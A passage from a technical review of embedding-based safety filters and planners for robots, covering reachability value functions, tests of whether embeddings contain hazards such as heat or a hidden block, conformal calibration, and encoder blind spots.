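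This rule needs a value function that distinguishes slightly risky actions from very risky ones. A value function built on an ordinary failure classifier often cannot do this, because the classifier's score stays nearly constant among safe states and then drops suddenly at the boundary. The steepness of V is the largest change in V per unit change in the state. Nakamura and colleagues prove that it is at most the steepness of ℓ times the larger of 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γL), where L measures how fast nearby states can move apart in one step.

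The theorem requires γL to be below 1. If L is 1.1 and γ is 0.9, V can be ten times as steep as ℓ. Raising γ to 0.95 would give more foresight, but γL would then be 1.045 and the theorem would no longer apply. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, it shows that a smooth ℓ is sufficient for a smooth V under these conditions, but doesn't prove the paper's stronger claim that a smooth ℓ is necessary.

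The researchers add a training penalty on steep changes in ℓ along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The penalty needs no extra labels, and in a car simulation it reduced the largest change in ℓ between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without lowering the classifier's F1 score. They also train the critic on equal shares of runs from the fallback policy and the task policy, because the fallback policy's cautious runs alone would contain few of the actions the critic must later evaluate.

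To choose an action, the program samples thousands of candidates, discards those that break the rule and picks the one closest to the task policy's action. Scoring 7,600 candidates with the critic took about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the results of 30 candidates with the world model took 115 milliseconds, and the program ran out of memory at 50.

In the car simulation, the task policy alone was safe in 41% of runs. With the smooth value function, both the switching filter and the new filter were safe in all 100 runs. The new filter's average correction was 1.1, 45% smaller than the switching filter's 2.0. However, smoothing had increased the switching filter's average correction from 1.5 to 2.0, so the reduction relative to the original switching filter is about 27%.

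The results with the bag of sweets are stronger. The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, with smoothing | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but in those cases the arm failed to lift the bag. The smoothed barrier function guided the arm to a safer grasp in many of them, although it succeeded in only 40% of trials from the starting position where the task policy's behaviour varied most. No spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Mixed training data helped in a separate test where the arm repeated an unsafe lift: with a filter trained without such data, the arm spilled sweets in 20% of trials. The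 filter has no formal guarantee, and a proof would require further assumptions about the encoder and the dynamics.

### Changing the encoder

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the reachability method and varied the encoder. They compared five pretrained encoders, either frozen or fine-tuned during filter training, with encoders trained for the task. They also compared two ways of checking an action: applying the critic directly, or predicting the next latent state first.

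The table shows some of their results in three simulations. In one, a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. In the other two, a car had to avoid obstacles, with the car seen from above in one and the scene viewed through the car's own camera in the other. Each cell gives the average number of steps per run spent in failure, then the task success rate over 50 runs. DINO-CLS uses one summary vector per image from the encoder DINOv2, while DINO uses all the patch vectors from that encoder. R3M is an encoder trained on first-person videos.

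| Filter | Humanoid | Car, overhead view | Car, own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.98 / 36% | 8.18 / 98% | 61.06 / 100% |
| DINO-CLS, frozen, critic | 1.28 / 34% | 4.96 / 98% | 48.62 / 44% |
| DINO-CLS, fine-tuned, critic | 0.42 / 44% | 0.60 / 98% | 30.68 / 26% |
| DINO, frozen, critic | 3.52 / 10% | 9.80 / 98% | 57.70 / 20% |
| DINO, frozen, world model | 1.86 / 54% | 9.44 / 98% | 35.16 / 22% |
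| R3M, frozen, critic | 1.88 / 38% | 8.44 / 98% | 73.42 / 86% |
| R3M, frozen, world model | 8.14 / 32% | 8.18 / 98% | 35.60 / 0% |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, but it often made the car with its own camera too cautious to reach its goal. Fine-tuning also changes the embeddings, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer works with the new encoder.

A filter can also make a robot less safe. In the full results, 14 of the 57 combinations of filter and environment had more violations than the task policy alone. A good failure classifier did not prevent this. The fine-tuned DINO classifier was among the best at matching the simulator's measure of failure in all three environments, but filters using DINO never had the fewest violations. Tabbara and colleagues suspect that DINO's very long vectors dilute safety-relevant information and make the value function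 harder to learn. Engineers who have measured a predicate's accuracy therefore still need to test the complete filter against a robot with no filter.

### Planning towards an embedding formula

A planner can use the robustness of an Embedding Temporal Logic formula to choose actions from the start, instead of waiting for a filter to intervene. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) describe a planner that samples many action sequences and uses a world model to predict the embeddings each would produce. It selects the sequence with the highest robustness, carries out only the first action, and plans again from a new camera image. The planner never converts embeddings back into positions.

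The researchers tested it on navigation in simulated homes, looking 15 steps ahead, and on pushing granules into a target arrangement, looking 10 steps ahead. The navigation rows show final robustness, which should be positive, and the granule rows show the distance between the final and target arrangements, which should be small. The last column shows results for a planner that used cosine similarity for navigation and chamfer distance for granules.

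| Task | Planning with L1 | Planning with L2 | Planning with cosine or chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: visit a room | 0.0031 | 0.0008 | 0.0021 |
| Navigation: visit either of two rooms | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | −0.0046 |
| Navigation: visit two rooms in order | −0.0336 | 0.0001 | −0.0274 |
| Granules: reach the target arrangement | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| Granules: avoid eight arrangements | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
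| Granules: reach the target and avoid the eight | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.32 |

(The paper's text gives L1 as −0.0036 instead of −0.0336.) L2's success with two rooms in order has a robustness of only 0.0001, which leaves almost no room for error. The scores are embedding distances, and the paper supports them with sample images of the final views rather than a physical success rate.

More surprisingly, in the granule results, the avoidance formula gave eight arrangements to avoid and no target, yet planning with L1 ended closer to the target than planning towards it. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the planner inferred from the forbidden images that the granules should not be scattered, and grouped them. This was the desired result, but the formula did not require it. Pushing the granules out of view might also have made the image differ from all eight.

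### When a predicate gives the planner no direction

A planner needs a score that improves before the task is complete. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris et al., 2026) points out that many predicates about objects lack such a score. If "the light is on" is 1 when true and −1 when false, "eventually the light is on" has a robustness score of −1 for every run in which the light stays off. An arm that narrowly misses the switch gets the same score as one that moves away from it.

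An embedding distance changes more gradually, so it does not have this problem in the same form. It may still change for the wrong reason, such as the arm moving in front of the camera. A saturated failure classifier has the problem, which is why the barrier function above needed smoothing.

Zoellner and colleagues replace robustness with a learned prediction of what an action will lead to. They train two networks on demonstrations. The first is a policy that can propose several different short movements, and the second predicts which predicates will be true after the next change in any predicate. That change may come long after the movement ends, so the second network can learn that moving towards a switch usually leads to the light coming on.

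At run time, a program translates the formula into an automaton, a graph whose states record how much of the instruction the robot has completed. States closer to completion have higher scores. Suppose the score is 0.25 when two events remain and 0.5 when one remains, and the next required event is turning on the light. A movement with an 80% chance of turning it on scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. A movement with a 10% chance scores 0.275, so the robot chooses the first.

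This allows the robot to combine behaviours in orders that no demonstration contained. In a two-dimensional navigation test, the researchers trained the robot on movements to single goals, and it completed every tested sequence of up to five goals. In CALVIN, a simulated environment with a switch, a button, a drawer and a sliding door, it averaged a 94.3% success rate across six kinds of composite instruction. A real arm pouring from a box into two bowls completed a repeating sequence in all five trials.

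Robustness was still useful for rules with a continuous margin, such as avoiding a region or keeping the gripper at a given angle. Correcting the chosen movements to increase robustness raised the share of CALVIN runs that completed the task and followed such a rule from 14% to 92.7%. The method computed its predicates from simulator state or estimates of the box's position, not embeddings, so the experiments do not directly test embedding predicates. The program also accounts for only the next event and cannot guarantee that the robot will satisfy the whole formula.

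### How errors combine

A filter based on V depends on the predicate, the world model and the learned value function, and errors in all three can push V in the same direction. In the bag example, suppose the world model wrongly predicts that braking will keep the tipping bag from spilling. The value of "tipping" then rises from −0.6 to min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.2. With ε = 0.3, the filter still prevents the arm from reaching that state. If the value network also overestimates by 0.15, the value becomes 0.35 and the filter allows the spill. An error in the predicate can have the same effect, because V stays positive if ℓ is positive for spilled sweets.

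Tabbara and colleagues' humanoid results show how much it matters that the world model predicts embeddings accurately. Checking actions with the world model raised the number of violations from 1.88 to 8.14 with R3M but lowered it from 3.52 to 1.86 with DINO. R3M's embeddings contained enough information for the critic, but the world model predicted them poorly.

Nakamura and colleagues' sweets filter probably failed for the same reason on stiffer bags of another brand, although it prevented spills from bags of the familiar brand in new colours. With one of the stiffer bags, it started to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar while the world model had learned only how the softer bag moves. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates in their later work, so that a filter can also avoid states it cannot predict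 reliably.

Prediction errors are more likely to let an unsafe action through when a planner searches over many actions. Suppose 100 candidate actions all have a true safety value of −0.1, where negative means unsafe, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. A filter that checks one action will wrongly accept it about 16% of the time. If a planner picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about +0.15, and the action will almost always look safe. Real errors are rarely independent, which reduces the effect, but a planner still tends to select the actions whose safety its model overestimates most.

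### Satisfying the score without meeting the requirement

Zoellner and colleagues measured an extreme case of this gap in CALVIN. Two earlier methods, LTLDoG and TeLoGraF, generate a sequence of future states together with the actions that should produce it. For single goals such as closing the drawer, the generated sequences satisfied the formula in 100% of trials, but the robot rarely achieved the goal when it carried out the actions. The predicate was exact, so the whole gap came from predicted states that the actions did not produce.

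A planner that uses an embedding predicate can fail even when it predicts a view correctly, because the view can satisfy the predicate without meeting the requirement. A robot told to keep the embedding of its view far from that of every picture of a spill can turn its camera towards the wall. A robot looking for a room might stop at a mirror that reflects it, or at another room with similar furniture. These cases are hypothetical, but the scores in the navigation experiment could not have revealed them, since a misleading view would also have scored highly.

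An engineer can look for such cases by measuring the physical outcome separately from the score that the planner maximises. In a simulator, the robot's true position shows whether it entered the room. On a real robot, a wheel sensor or a second camera may be able to check this. Requiring the view to resemble normal operation, as described earlier, helps when the camera is pointed at the wall, but not when the robot is in the wrong room. A second encoder can reject some of the remaining cases if it does not make the same mistakes as the first, but this is hard to ensure when both learned from similar images.

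## Testing whether the embedding contains the hazard

The filters and planners in the previous section cannot react to a hazard that leaves the embedding unchanged, so engineers have to test a predicate's grounding before relying on it. They can do much of this testing with recorded runs and a few staged scenes.

The tests should show where information about the hazard was lost, because the remedy depends on this. An ordinary camera does not measure a pan's temperature, and no encoder can add that measurement. If an obstacle is clearly visible in the image but missing from the embedding, another encoder may help. Other failures, such as a spill from an opaque bottle, become visible only after they happen.

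Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that a second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but not information the sensors missed. This limit holds because two states that produce the same observation have the same embedding under every encoder.

### Heat that a colour camera does not measure

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use the term "estimation gap" for cases where the observations do not reveal whether the robot is currently violating a constraint. In their experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. The arm had a colour camera and an infrared camera that covered 57 to 77°C. A program labelled a moment as a failure when the average brightness of the wax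 in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C.

The researchers recorded 180 lifts and trained one world model on the colour images and another on both kinds of image. They built a reachability filter on each model. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so only the filter could prevent a failure. The filter using both kinds of image lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the one using only colour images failed in 85%.

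Late intervention does not explain most of these failures. The colour-only filter intervened at an average brightness of 0.587, below the limit, although the timing varied widely. Its fallback policy then left the pan where it was. The colour-only world model had learned little about the effect of lifting. In 14.9% of its held-out predictions, it forecast a violation that did not happen, compared with 0.4% for the model with both cameras. One of these false forecasts was for a pan that the arm was lifting off the heat. If the model predicts that lifting is as dangerous as waiting, the fallback policy will not favour lifting.

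A simulation by the same researchers shows a stranger version of this failure. A car heats up while it is on a hot disc, and its colour image shows a burn only after it drives off. The filter with infrared images made the car leave the disc before it overheated, but the colour-only filter made it stop on the disc. Under the safety Bellman equation, staying has the higher value because the failure classifier's score remains positive while the car is on the disc, however hot it gets, whereas driving off may reveal a burn and make the score negative. This failure was hard to foresee from the colour-only model's 16-step safety predictions, which had an F1 score of 0.927, compared with 0.967 for the model that also had infrared.

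### Measuring how much the embedding reveals

Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap with mutual information, which is the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about a safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, which measures how uncertain the label is before the observation X is known. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Dividing the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | X), by H(Y) gives a score between 0, if the observation reveals nothing about the label, and 1, if it determines the label.

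Nobody can compute H(Y | X) directly for camera images, so the researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that converts a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers into a probability of failure. They measure the probe's average logarithmic error, called cross-entropy, on data not used to train it. On average, this error is at least H(Y | X), so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

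| Measure on the wax task | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy of the probe | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Balanced accuracy of the probe | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

Like the agreement figures for ETL monitors, an accuracy of 0.870 can overstate a probe's performance when the condition is rare. Suppose 150 of 1,000 frames are unsafe, and a probe flags 42 of them along with 22 safe frames. It classifies 870 frames correctly but misses 72% of the unsafe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for safe and unsafe frames, is 0.627, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The entropy of the label is 0.61 bits, so a normalised score of 0.221 would leave about 0.48 bits of uncertainty.

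A high probe score is good evidence that the embedding contains the information, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a linear probe may miss a pattern that a larger network would find. The probe reads only the embedding, so a low score also doesn't show whether the camera failed to capture the information or the encoder discarded it. Training a new network on the raw images, or asking a person to judge them, can help distinguish these cases. The wax results are also rough, because the researchers kept only a tenth of 40 recorded runs for the evaluation.

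### Failures that become visible too late

An embedding can pass this test and still be useless for preventing failures. In a second experiment, an arm had to tilt an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice, without spilling more than five grains. Colour images had a normalised mutual information of 0.962 with the spill label because spilled rice is visible on the plate. But before a spill, the images do not show what is in the bottle. The robot can therefore recognise the failure once it happens but cannot reliably predict it, which Kim and colleagues call a prediction gap.

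One experiment measured the gap with a policy trained to pour, a full bottle and no active filter. At each decision, a world model predicted the result of the next 16 actions. Over 50 trials, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger did so only once.

The researchers also propose an offline test that needs no new robot trials. The world model receives three recorded steps and predicts the next 16 under the recorded actions. A classifier labels the predictions safe or unsafe, and a program compares these labels with what happened. The test exposed the problem on the wax task, where the F1 score was 0.899 with colour images and 0.986 with both cameras. On the rice task the scores were 0.988 and 0.991, high enough that most engineers would have seen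 no problem.

The published error rates imply that the two rice models disagreed in only about 1% of test sequences. The model with touch was correct in about three-quarters of those cases. Most of the sequences were probably easy, because the spill had already started or the arm barely tilted the bottle. An engineer who runs this test should therefore report a separate score for sequences that start before a failure and end after it.

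### What the remedies cost

For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The infrared camera was needed for training but not for operation. The normalised mutual information was 0.15, no better than before, because the training objective adds nothing to what the colour camera measures. But the F1 score of the predictions rose to 0.943, and the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

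A filter without temperature data can apparently learn that lifting reduces the risk, but it cannot learn when to lift. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.522, compared with 0.695 for the filter with both cameras, and its timing varied almost three times as much. If brightness rises evenly with temperature, these averages correspond to about 67 and 71°C. A robot that needs to heat the wax to 70°C would often stop too soon if it used the filter without temperature data.

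For the rice task, the researchers kept the world models and calibrated the filter's threshold on 50 recorded spills, with an error level of 12%. The colour-only filter had to stop the arm whenever the predicted probability of a spill reached 2%, while the threshold for the filter with touch was 24%. They tested each filter in 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| World model | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
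|---|---|---|
| Colour | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through about as many spills as the calibration allows. But the colour-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless movements, because it could barely distinguish empty bottles from full ones.

### Scenes that differ only in the hazard

Mutual information averages over all recorded situations, so a rare hazard hardly affects it. Mootz and colleagues used pairs of scenes to test for a particular hazard. They simulated a ball in a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The encoder received camera images along with the ball's position and velocity, and only the images showed the block. Each action consisted of five pushes and counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

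The two scenes in each pair have the same ball position, velocity and action. Only the block's position differs, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The researchers found 1,794 such pairs by simulation and drew 600 at random.

The world model's encoder had left the block out of its latent states. The median distance between the latent states of the two scenes in a pair was about 0.00001 of the distance between latent states from different pairs. A classifier trained on these latent states gave almost identical scores to both scenes, so the calibrated filter made the same decision for both in every pair. It refused the action in 484 pairs. In the other 116 it accepted the action, which allowed a collision in one of the two scenes each time.

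The block was visible, but training the world model did not require the encoder to represent it. The encoder learned to produce latent states from which the model can predict the next ones, and it can do this well while ignoring an object. Accurate predictions are therefore no evidence of grounding. As *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out, an encoder can merge physically different states without any detectable error in the latent model.

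On a real robot, an engineer can make a scene pair by keeping the camera and arm still and taking one picture without a dummy hand and one with it. Each pair takes a minute and needs no training. It also helps to make control pairs, in which the hazard stays the same and something harmless changes, such as the lighting or a cup in the background. An embedding predicate is unlikely to work if the control pairs are further apart in the embedding than the scene pairs.

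### Counting the overlap by hand

Scene pairs show whether the embedding retains one chosen hazard. Mootz and colleagues use a measure they call overlap to estimate how cautious a filter must be in general with a given embedding. They take recorded transitions, each consisting of an embedding, an action and a label (safe or hazard), and group those with similar embeddings and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard transition. The following invented example has four cells.

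| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 14 |
| D | 0 | 5 |

Of the 100 safe transitions, 50 share a cell with a hazard (30 in B and 20 in C), so the overlap is 0.50. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject cells B, C and D to avoid accepting a recorded hazard, which means rejecting 50% of the safe transitions. It can accept everything in A, so it never has to reject more than that. The same argument works for any number of cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can reject without accepting a recorded hazard.

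The measure is strict, since accepting the single hazard in cell B would reduce the refusals from 50% to 20%. It also depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any embedding, so overlap is useful only for comparing embeddings on the same data with the same number of cells. Mootz and colleagues used 900 cells for 96,000 transitions, or about 107 per cell. Because 16.8% of the transitions were hazards, an embedding must separate the two classes almost perfectly for a cell to contain no hazards.

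### Training a separate safety encoder

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels. The simplest design uses the labels only to train a classifier on top of the existing world model. In the joint design, the world model's encoder also learns to predict the labels. The third design leaves the world model unchanged and adds a small second encoder trained only on the labels. The planner uses the world model's latent states, and the filter uses the second encoder's. This avoids the problem Tabbara and colleagues had with fine-tuning, which changes the embeddings the world model needs.

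All three filters had a conformal threshold with an error level of 2%.

| Result | Classifier only | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs decided correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
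| Goals reached with the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Runs that ended in contact with the block | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The separate encoder retained information about the block and refused about half as many safe actions as the other designs. Halving or doubling the number of embedding clusters did not remove its advantage in overlap. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block.

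However, the separate encoder had more contacts than the other two designs. Adding the last two rows gives 7% for the separate encoder, 4% for the classifier-only design and 1% for joint training. This may be partly because the other filters stopped the ball before most goals, which left fewer opportunities for a collision.

The refusal rates also depend on more than the information in each embedding. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on the simulator's full state, which fully determines the label, and it still refused 25.9% of safe actions. The separate encoder did better with only 20 numbers, presumably because it put the relevant information in a form that a small classifier could use. The scene pairs are therefore the clearest evidence that the world model left the block out of its embedding.

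All these results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The researchers trained the world model and the joint version only once each. A different balance between prediction and safety labels might have made joint training more effective. A separate encoder would not have solved the wax problem, because the colour images contained no temperature information.

### How a 2% bound can conceal a 15% miss rate

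The classifier-only filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, within its 2% limit, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. Both figures are possible because most hazards involved walls, which never moved. For example, if 900 of 1,000 hazards involve a wall and 100 involve the block, a filter that accepts 3 wall hazards and 15 block hazards accepts 18 in total, or 1.8%.

The conformal guarantee applies to a hazard drawn at random from the same mixture as the calibration data. It does not separately limit the rate of missed hazards for any one kind. In a kitchen, for example, if near collisions with the table edge are frequent in that mixture, a predicate could meet the overall guarantee and still often miss hazards involving a hand.

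An engineer can instead calibrate each kind of hazard separately and use the most cautious threshold. At a 2% error level, each kind needs at least 49 calibration examples. If the embedding does not contain one of the hazards, this threshold will cause many more refusals, but the engineer can see the problem before deployment. The engineer also has to list the hazards in advance, because calibration does not protect against kinds of hazard missing from the calibration set.

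In the maze experiment, the bound is also not guaranteed to hold for the planner's runs. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, but a planner chooses its actions deliberately, so its runs are not exchangeable with the calibration data. They leave an extension to planned actions for future work.

### Image pairs that pretrained encoders confuse

The maze encoder was small and learned from a single environment, but many large pretrained encoders also confuse scenes that people easily tell apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for "CLIP-blind" pairs, which are images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2. It asked people 300 simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and they answered 95.7% correctly.

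The confusions fell into nine groups, including orientation, number, position and the presence of a particular feature. Larger CLIP models improved on only two, colour and the state of an object. An embedding predicate with a cosine distance threshold of 0.05 would treat both images of any such pair as equally good matches for a target that shows one of them.

Newer CLIP-type encoders still have this weakness. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) edited one detail at a time, such as the colour of a tin or the number of objects, in 80 realistic synthetic scenes, changing 8% of the pixels on average. The CLIP similarity between an original and its edited version was 0.986, compared with 0.609 for unrelated scenes. A predicate for such a detail would need a distance threshold below about 0.014, and a slight camera movement could easily change the distance by more than that.

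Delisle and Perona then tested whether 22 encoders could match the original and edited images with the corresponding captions. Random scores would succeed in 16.7% of cases. The best encoder, a version of SigLIP 2 from 2025, succeeded in 13.9%, and MetaCLIP 2, also from 2025, in 8.9%. The encoders did best when the edit changed a colour, but 21 of the 22 succeeded in at most 5.8% of cases when two objects swapped colours. These results are a serious warning about predicates with text targets, but less direct evidence about predicates that compare images with images.

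*Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether comparing image embeddings can identify a view that contradicts three others, for example because two objects have changed places. It has 1,000 questions and covers 17 encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2 models. The test takes the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the rest as each encoder's answer. Accuracy ranged from 16.9 to 21.7% across the encoders, below the 25% expected from guessing, and from 5.0 to 9.9% when objects had changed places. People were right in 97% of cases. The change of viewpoint probably affected the embeddings more than the contradiction did. The encoders all predate 2025, so the test doesn't show how newer ones would perform.

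Whether the embedding contains a hazard can also depend on where the hazard appears in the image. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports blind spots at particular image positions in the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL and InternVL, two recent families of vision-language models. Many remained in larger versions, and one larger encoder had additional blind spots at the top and bottom edges. A test that always places the hand in the middle of the table would miss these blind spots.

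More encouragingly, encoders trained on images alone, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, can evidently preserve fine detail that CLIP does not make easy to use. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) compares encoders for detecting defects in manufactured products from a single example. The probability that a defective item ranked above a sound one was 96.1% with DINOv3, 95.2% with DINOv2 and 79.0% with CLIP. It is difficult to transfer this advantage to CLIP. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports gains of only two to three percentage points on CLIP-blind pairs after aligning CLIP with DINOv2.

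### Dropped by the encoder or ignored by the distance

Two images that a model confuses may still differ in its encoder's output. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same CLIP image encoder with unchanged weights. In one test, two images differ only in whether an object is to the left or the right of another. CLIP matched both images with their captions in 1.9% of cases, while LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained the left-right difference.

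CLIP compares images with text through a single summary vector, but LLaVA-1.5 receives the vectors of all 576 image patches. When Li and colleagues retrained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary vector, its score on this test fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. But patches alone were not enough. When the researchers converted LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces one vector per image, it scored 95.1% when given the image and a question about the spatial relation, and 0% without the question.

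When a predicate fails to distinguish two scenes, the engineer's easiest next step is to train a probe on the patch vectors. If the probe separates the scenes, the engineer can keep the encoder and replace the plain distance with a trained classifier or projector. If even a larger probe fails, the encoder has probably discarded the information about the hazard. A separate safety encoder is then worth trying if a person can see the difference in the robot's own images.

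### An order for the tests

The tests differ greatly in cost, and an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary. An engineer could run them in this order.

1. List the physical hazards, including the rare ones, and decide how to label each of them without using the embedding.
2. Show people the robot's own images, at the encoder's resolution, and ask whether the hazard is present. If they cannot tell, try a network trained on the raw sensor data. If that fails too, add a sensor.
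3. Make scene pairs for each hazard and control pairs for harmless changes, with the hazard at different positions in the image. Check whether the predicate separates the scene pairs and ignores the control pairs.
4. If it does not, train probes on the summary vector and on the patch vectors. Report normalised mutual information and balanced accuracy for each hazard.
5. For a filter or planner, test the world model's predictions on sequences that start before a failure and end after it. Include actions that should prevent the failure, such as lifting the pan.
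6. If several encoders are still candidates, compare their overlap on the same transitions with the same number of cells.
7. Calibrate the threshold separately for each hazard and measure how many safe actions the filter refuses. A very high refusal rate suggests that the embedding lacks information, even if the filter meets its limit on misses.
8. Run the complete system with and without the filter, and measure the physical outcome with an independent sensor. On the simulated hot disc, only a thermometer would have shown that the stationary car was overheating.

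## Finding out what a predicate responds to

A predicate can pass every test on recorded scenes and still respond to something other than the hazard. A state-based predicate, such as "the gripper is at least 0.5 m from the hand", is easier to check because a reviewer can reason about its threshold. If the gripper moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 2²/(2 × 3), or about 0.67 m, to stop, so the reviewer can object that 0.5 m is too short without running the robot. The reviewer can't do this for the grasp predicate described earlier, "the distance to the nearest target embedding is at most 0.409", because 0.409 doesn't correspond to any measurable quantity in the room. Kapoor and colleagues list this as one of the main limitations of Embedding Temporal Logic, and write that its predicates are "not yet fully interpretable in human-understandable terms".

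### What a reviewer can no longer do

A safety review normally traces each predicate back to a written requirement. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes a way to do this and illustrates it with an experimental NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model rewrites the English requirement as several unambiguous versions, and an engineer picks one by accepting or rejecting example runs. Software then turns the chosen version into a temporal-logic formula with two predicates, "on path" and "cone encounter". Each is true if the CLIP similarity between the camera image and a set of captions exceeds 0.4.

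The reviewer can trace every step from the sentence to the formula, but can't trace the 0.4 threshold any further. The requirement is to reach the cone, and a similarity score might exceed 0.4 when the cone is only in view. Mavridou and colleagues present a research idea with one short image sequence, so they do not measure how often this would happen.

The reviewer can also no longer predict a verdict. A gloved hand 0.4 m from the gripper violates the half-metre rule whatever the glove looks like, but the reviewer has to compute an embedding distance to find out how a yellow glove affects it. A wrong verdict is also hard to trace, because the reference images, the encoder, the distance function or the threshold could have caused it.

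### Images on either side of the threshold

The easiest remedy is to sort recorded frames by their distance to the target and look at them. The frames just inside and just outside the threshold are more informative than the closest ones, which are mostly near-copies of the reference image. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar effect for features inside a robot's policy, where strong activations occur on a few frames that look alike, while weak ones occur on many kinds of frame.

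In the grasp example, these are steps 14 and 15, at distances of 0.403 and 0.427. The gripper holds the object only at step 15, but the arm and its shadow may also have moved. Comparing such pairs from many runs narrows the possibilities. If the shadow falls differently in each pair and the grasp is the only change common to all of them, the grasp is the more likely explanation. But if two things always change together, the recordings can't show which one the predicate responds to, and a gripper that closes on an object nearly always covers part of it.

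### Decoding the embedding

A world model with a decoder lets an engineer view embeddings for which no photograph exists. Suppose the current view's embedding is at L2 distance 0.6 from the target and the threshold is 0.409. Moving the embedding in a straight line towards the target reduces the distance in proportion, so the verdict changes after 1 − 0.409/0.6, or about 32% of the way. The engineer decodes the embeddings just before and after that point and compares the pictures. If the liquid stays the same but the floor tiles change colour, the predicate needs another reference image.

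The decoded images can mislead. All the states in a fiber decode to the same image, so the decoder fills in whatever the embedding lacks. If a cup stood by the sink in every training image, the decoder may draw a cup there even if the embedding doesn't contain one. Points on the straight line may not correspond to any possible scene. A sharp picture of a puddle shows only that the embedding contains the puddle, which may still contribute very little to the distance.

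### Dividing the distance among patches

When a predicate compares images patch by patch with L2, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences in all the patches, so each patch's contribution can be calculated exactly. In the earlier example, a puddle changes one number in one patch by 1, and a camera movement changes one number in each of 256 patches by 0.1. If both happen at once and affect different numbers, the squared distance is 1 + 256 × 0.01 = 3.56. The puddle accounts for 28% of it and the camera movement for 72%.

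A reviewer looking at a heat map of these shares would wrongly conclude that the predicate responds mainly to the puddle. The patch with the puddle has a share of about 28% and every other patch has about 0.3%, so the map would show one bright square on a dark background. Adding up the shares by region avoids this mistake.

A patch's location can also mislead. Encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 mix information between patches, so an object elsewhere in the image can change a patch's vector. An engineer can check for this by replacing the suspected region with matching floor from another frame, encoding the edited image and measuring the distance again. The same test works for a predicate that uses one vector for the whole image. A plain grey square is a poor replacement because the encoder may represent it as a new object.

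### Readable but unused

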